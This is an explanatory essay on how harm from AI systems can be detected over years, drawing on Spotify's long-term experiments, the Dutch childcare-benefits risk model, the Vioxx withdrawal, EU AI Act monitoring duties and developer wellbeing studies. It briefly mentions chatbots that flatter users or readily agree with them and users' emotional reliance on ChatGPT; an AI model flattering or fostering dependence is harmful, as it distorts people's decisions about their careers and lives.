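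The adviser's developer would struggle to copy this because of step 1. The researchers had learned the starting beliefs from 200 older podcasts. When they replaced those beliefs with uninformative ones in a simulation, the algorithm did about as badly as one that waited the full 60 days. The developer would need many earlier versions of the adviser, each with three years of results, and it has none. Spotify was also optimising for listening rather than wellbeing.

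If a bandit algorithm moves nearly everyone off a version that looks bad after two months, too few people remain on it to show whether it was bad after three years. The developer should therefore keep a holdout group of fixed size, whatever the algorithm recommends.

### Which adviser made the difference?

If a listener clicked on a recommended podcast and started it, Spotify credited the recommendation with all her listening to that podcast over the next 60 days. If she ignored the recommendation and later found the podcast by searching, Spotify gave the recommendation no credit. This rule is easy to apply but can be wrong, because she may have clicked on a podcast a friend had already persuaded her to try, or searched for one because she remembered the recommendation.

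Responsibility for career decisions is harder to assign. Suppose a client asks two chatbots whether to resign, both say yes, and she resigns. If she needed both answers to resign, she would have kept her job without either one. Each chatbot is then fully responsible by the test of whether removing its answer would have changed her decision, and adding up their effects counts her loss twice. If one yes would have been enough, removing either answer changes nothing, so neither chatbot is responsible by the same test.

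In a randomised trial, clients in both groups talk to their sisters, meet recruiters and use other chatbots. The trial therefore measures what this adviser adds to those influences, without anyone having to work out how much each one contributed to a particular client's outcome. That is what the developer wants to know, but the result may change when a rival releases a new model.

To measure the effects of two advisers separately and together, researchers would need four groups, one for each combination. For ten advisers, they would need 1,024 groups. The companies would also have to cooperate, and participants would have to avoid chatbots they can open on their phones. Clients can also affect one another, for example when a hundred people get the same tip and apply for the same job. The Spotify model assumes that this kind of interference doesn't happen.

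Even after a clear finding of harm, the developer may not know what to change, because it may have altered the adviser's tone, memory and sources of job data over three years. Sigerson and colleagues list as an open question whether anyone can isolate the long-term effect of one refinement in a product that keeps changing. A developer can prepare for this by randomly assigning the adviser's most worrying features, such as how readily it agrees with users, separately from the rest.

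### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal shows how slowly a government can correct its decisions when most of these arrangements are missing. From about 2005 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority made thousands of families repay childcare benefit, often in sums that ruined them. An algorithm played a limited part, although people often blame it. The finance ministry described its role to parliament in *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021).

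The algorithm was a risk model that the authority used from April 2013 to November 2019. Each month, before payments went out, it scored draft decisions on childcare and housing benefit from 0 to 1 for the risk of errors. It was trained on thousands of applications that staff had judged correct or incorrect. The authority selected the highest-scoring applications for a manual check, as many as the available staff could handle. Not having Dutch nationality raised the score. People with Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch, although press accounts often say that dual nationality raised the score. The model did not determine whether anyone had committed fraud or how much they had to repay.

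It was officials who held back new payments or increases during a check, sometimes for months. They didn't know an applicant's score or why the model had selected her. They asked parents for documents and wrongly cut the benefit if the papers never arrived or the office failed to register them properly. Under the authority's "all or nothing" reading of the law, a parent who could not prove a small part of her costs could lose the whole year's benefit. *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of the House of Representatives' inquiry, found that the state had treated people who made small mistakes as fraudsters. Officials also acted without the model in 2014, when they stopped payments to some 300 parents because they suspected the childminding agency the parents used.

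As early as 2013, the deputy ombudsman questioned the authority's use of nationality and, after hearing its explanation, said that the rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in practice. Staff went on to evaluate the model's technical performance and how much money it brought in. They removed nationality from the childcare model in October 2018 because it no longer helped to predict errors. The ministry admits that staff paid too little attention to the model's purpose and overall output, and did not examine these properly until late 2019.

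The authority could have studied the effect on families. Because the cut-off depended on staffing, a score that led to a check in one month might have led to immediate payment in another. Researchers could have compared the later debts of families with similar scores on either side of the cut-off.

People who saw the harm often lacked the power to stop it. In 2017 the national ombudsman recommended compensation for families whose payments had stopped in 2014, but he could not order it. Parliament could have acted, but it received "late, incomplete and wrong information", according to DutchNews.nl (2020). One MP told DutchNews.nl (2021) that he had spent three years working almost full-time to expose the case. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, kept approving the all-or-nothing approach even after its consequences were known (DutchNews.nl, *Childcare benefit report slams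 failings which ruined lives*, 2024), but changed course in 2019.

The authority stopped using the model that November because it needed the staff to deal with a backlog of objections and complaints. Managers formally shut it down in July 2020 because it did not meet privacy law. Neither decision was a response to what had happened to the families.

The Council of Europe's *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands* (2021) is more favourable, concluding that the country's legal safeguards did eventually work. The government resigned in January 2021, and compensation followed. According to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026), about 69,000 people applied and the state recognised more than 43,000 as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000.

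But it was very difficult to decide so late who had suffered and how much. In March 2026, about 9,000 parents were waiting for a commission to assess their individual losses, and Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026) says clearing the queue would have taken another 15 years. The government asked them to use faster routes with standard amounts instead. Parents can still request an individual calculation, but they may get less because it involves a closer look at what caused their losses.

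The state also seems to have compensated many people by mistake. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports on an investigation by the newspaper NRC, which put the number at 20,000 or more, based on seven insiders and internal documents. For years, officials had assumed that the authority stopped many parents' benefits without warning. They could have checked this against the authority's records of letters sent. Government auditors examined those records only in 2025 and found them accurate and complete, according to the state's lawyer in a case described by Welingelichte Kringen's *Gezin dat helemaal geen slachtoffer toeslagenschandaal was kreeg toch 7 ton*. The family in that case had received more than €690,000. Their lawyer disputes the ruling and expects an appeal.

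### Would existing monitoring find a small decline?

Drug regulators have long experience of finding harm after a drug is released. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects, and analysts look for events that appear unusually often in reports about one drug. This works best for rare and distinctive reactions, and badly when a drug makes a common problem somewhat more common. Rofecoxib, a painkiller sold as Vioxx from 1999, increased the risk of heart attacks, but many of its users were at an age when heart attacks are common anyway, so a doctor who saw one had little reason to suspect the drug.

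A trial in 2000 found more heart attacks with rofecoxib than with another painkiller, naproxen, but the manufacturer argued that naproxen was protecting people's hearts. The dispute lasted until 2004, when a placebo-controlled trial of about 2,600 people found 46 heart attacks, strokes and similar events with rofecoxib and 26 with placebo. The company withdrew the drug, which about 80 million people had taken. Nobody would report a loss of 0.05 points in life satisfaction as a side effect, but a large enough randomised trial that measured satisfaction would find it, and regulators in the United States and the EU can require new studies after approval.

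Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on their performance throughout the systems' lifetime. The Dutch risk model would probably count as high-risk today, because that category includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. An adviser that people consult about their own careers probably would not.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The delay may not cover the monitoring duty in Article 72, because the Commission's proposal limited it to Chapter III and Article 72 is in a later chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI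 systems* dates the monitoring duty from 2 August 2026 for AI in certain regulated products. Providers may therefore have to monitor whether their systems meet requirements that do not yet apply.

The Commission proposed dropping the standard monitoring plan that all providers would have had to follow, according to a Council of the EU document. It has planned a voluntary template instead. Article 72 does not require providers to use a comparison group or measure wellbeing, so a provider could comply fully and still miss a small average decline in wellbeing. The separate duty to report serious incidents covers events such as deaths and serious damage to health.

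The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to describing the problem. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks every year, including serious harm to people's physical and mental wellbeing. Independent auditors check the assessments, and approved researchers can request data. A job adviser with a million clients a year is far too small for these rules to apply, and even a covered platform can assess its risks without following anyone for three years. Of these arrangements, only a randomised study ordered by a drug regulator would reliably detect a decline as small as the adviser's, and drug law doesn't let any regulator order one for career advice.

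### What developers track

Most of what AI developers publish about wellbeing covers what happens in conversations. For example, Anthropic's 2026 study of personal guidance measured flattery but not how people's decisions turned out.

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users in a given week showed signs of possible suicidal planning, and that a similar share showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. These checks could reveal acute distress or a change in how a new model behaves, but they would not detect that a former user was slightly less happy with her job in 2029.

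OpenAI also worked with MIT Media Lab researchers on a randomised trial that followed 981 people for four weeks in 2025. People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants largely chose how much to use it, so the trial could not show that heavier use was the cause.
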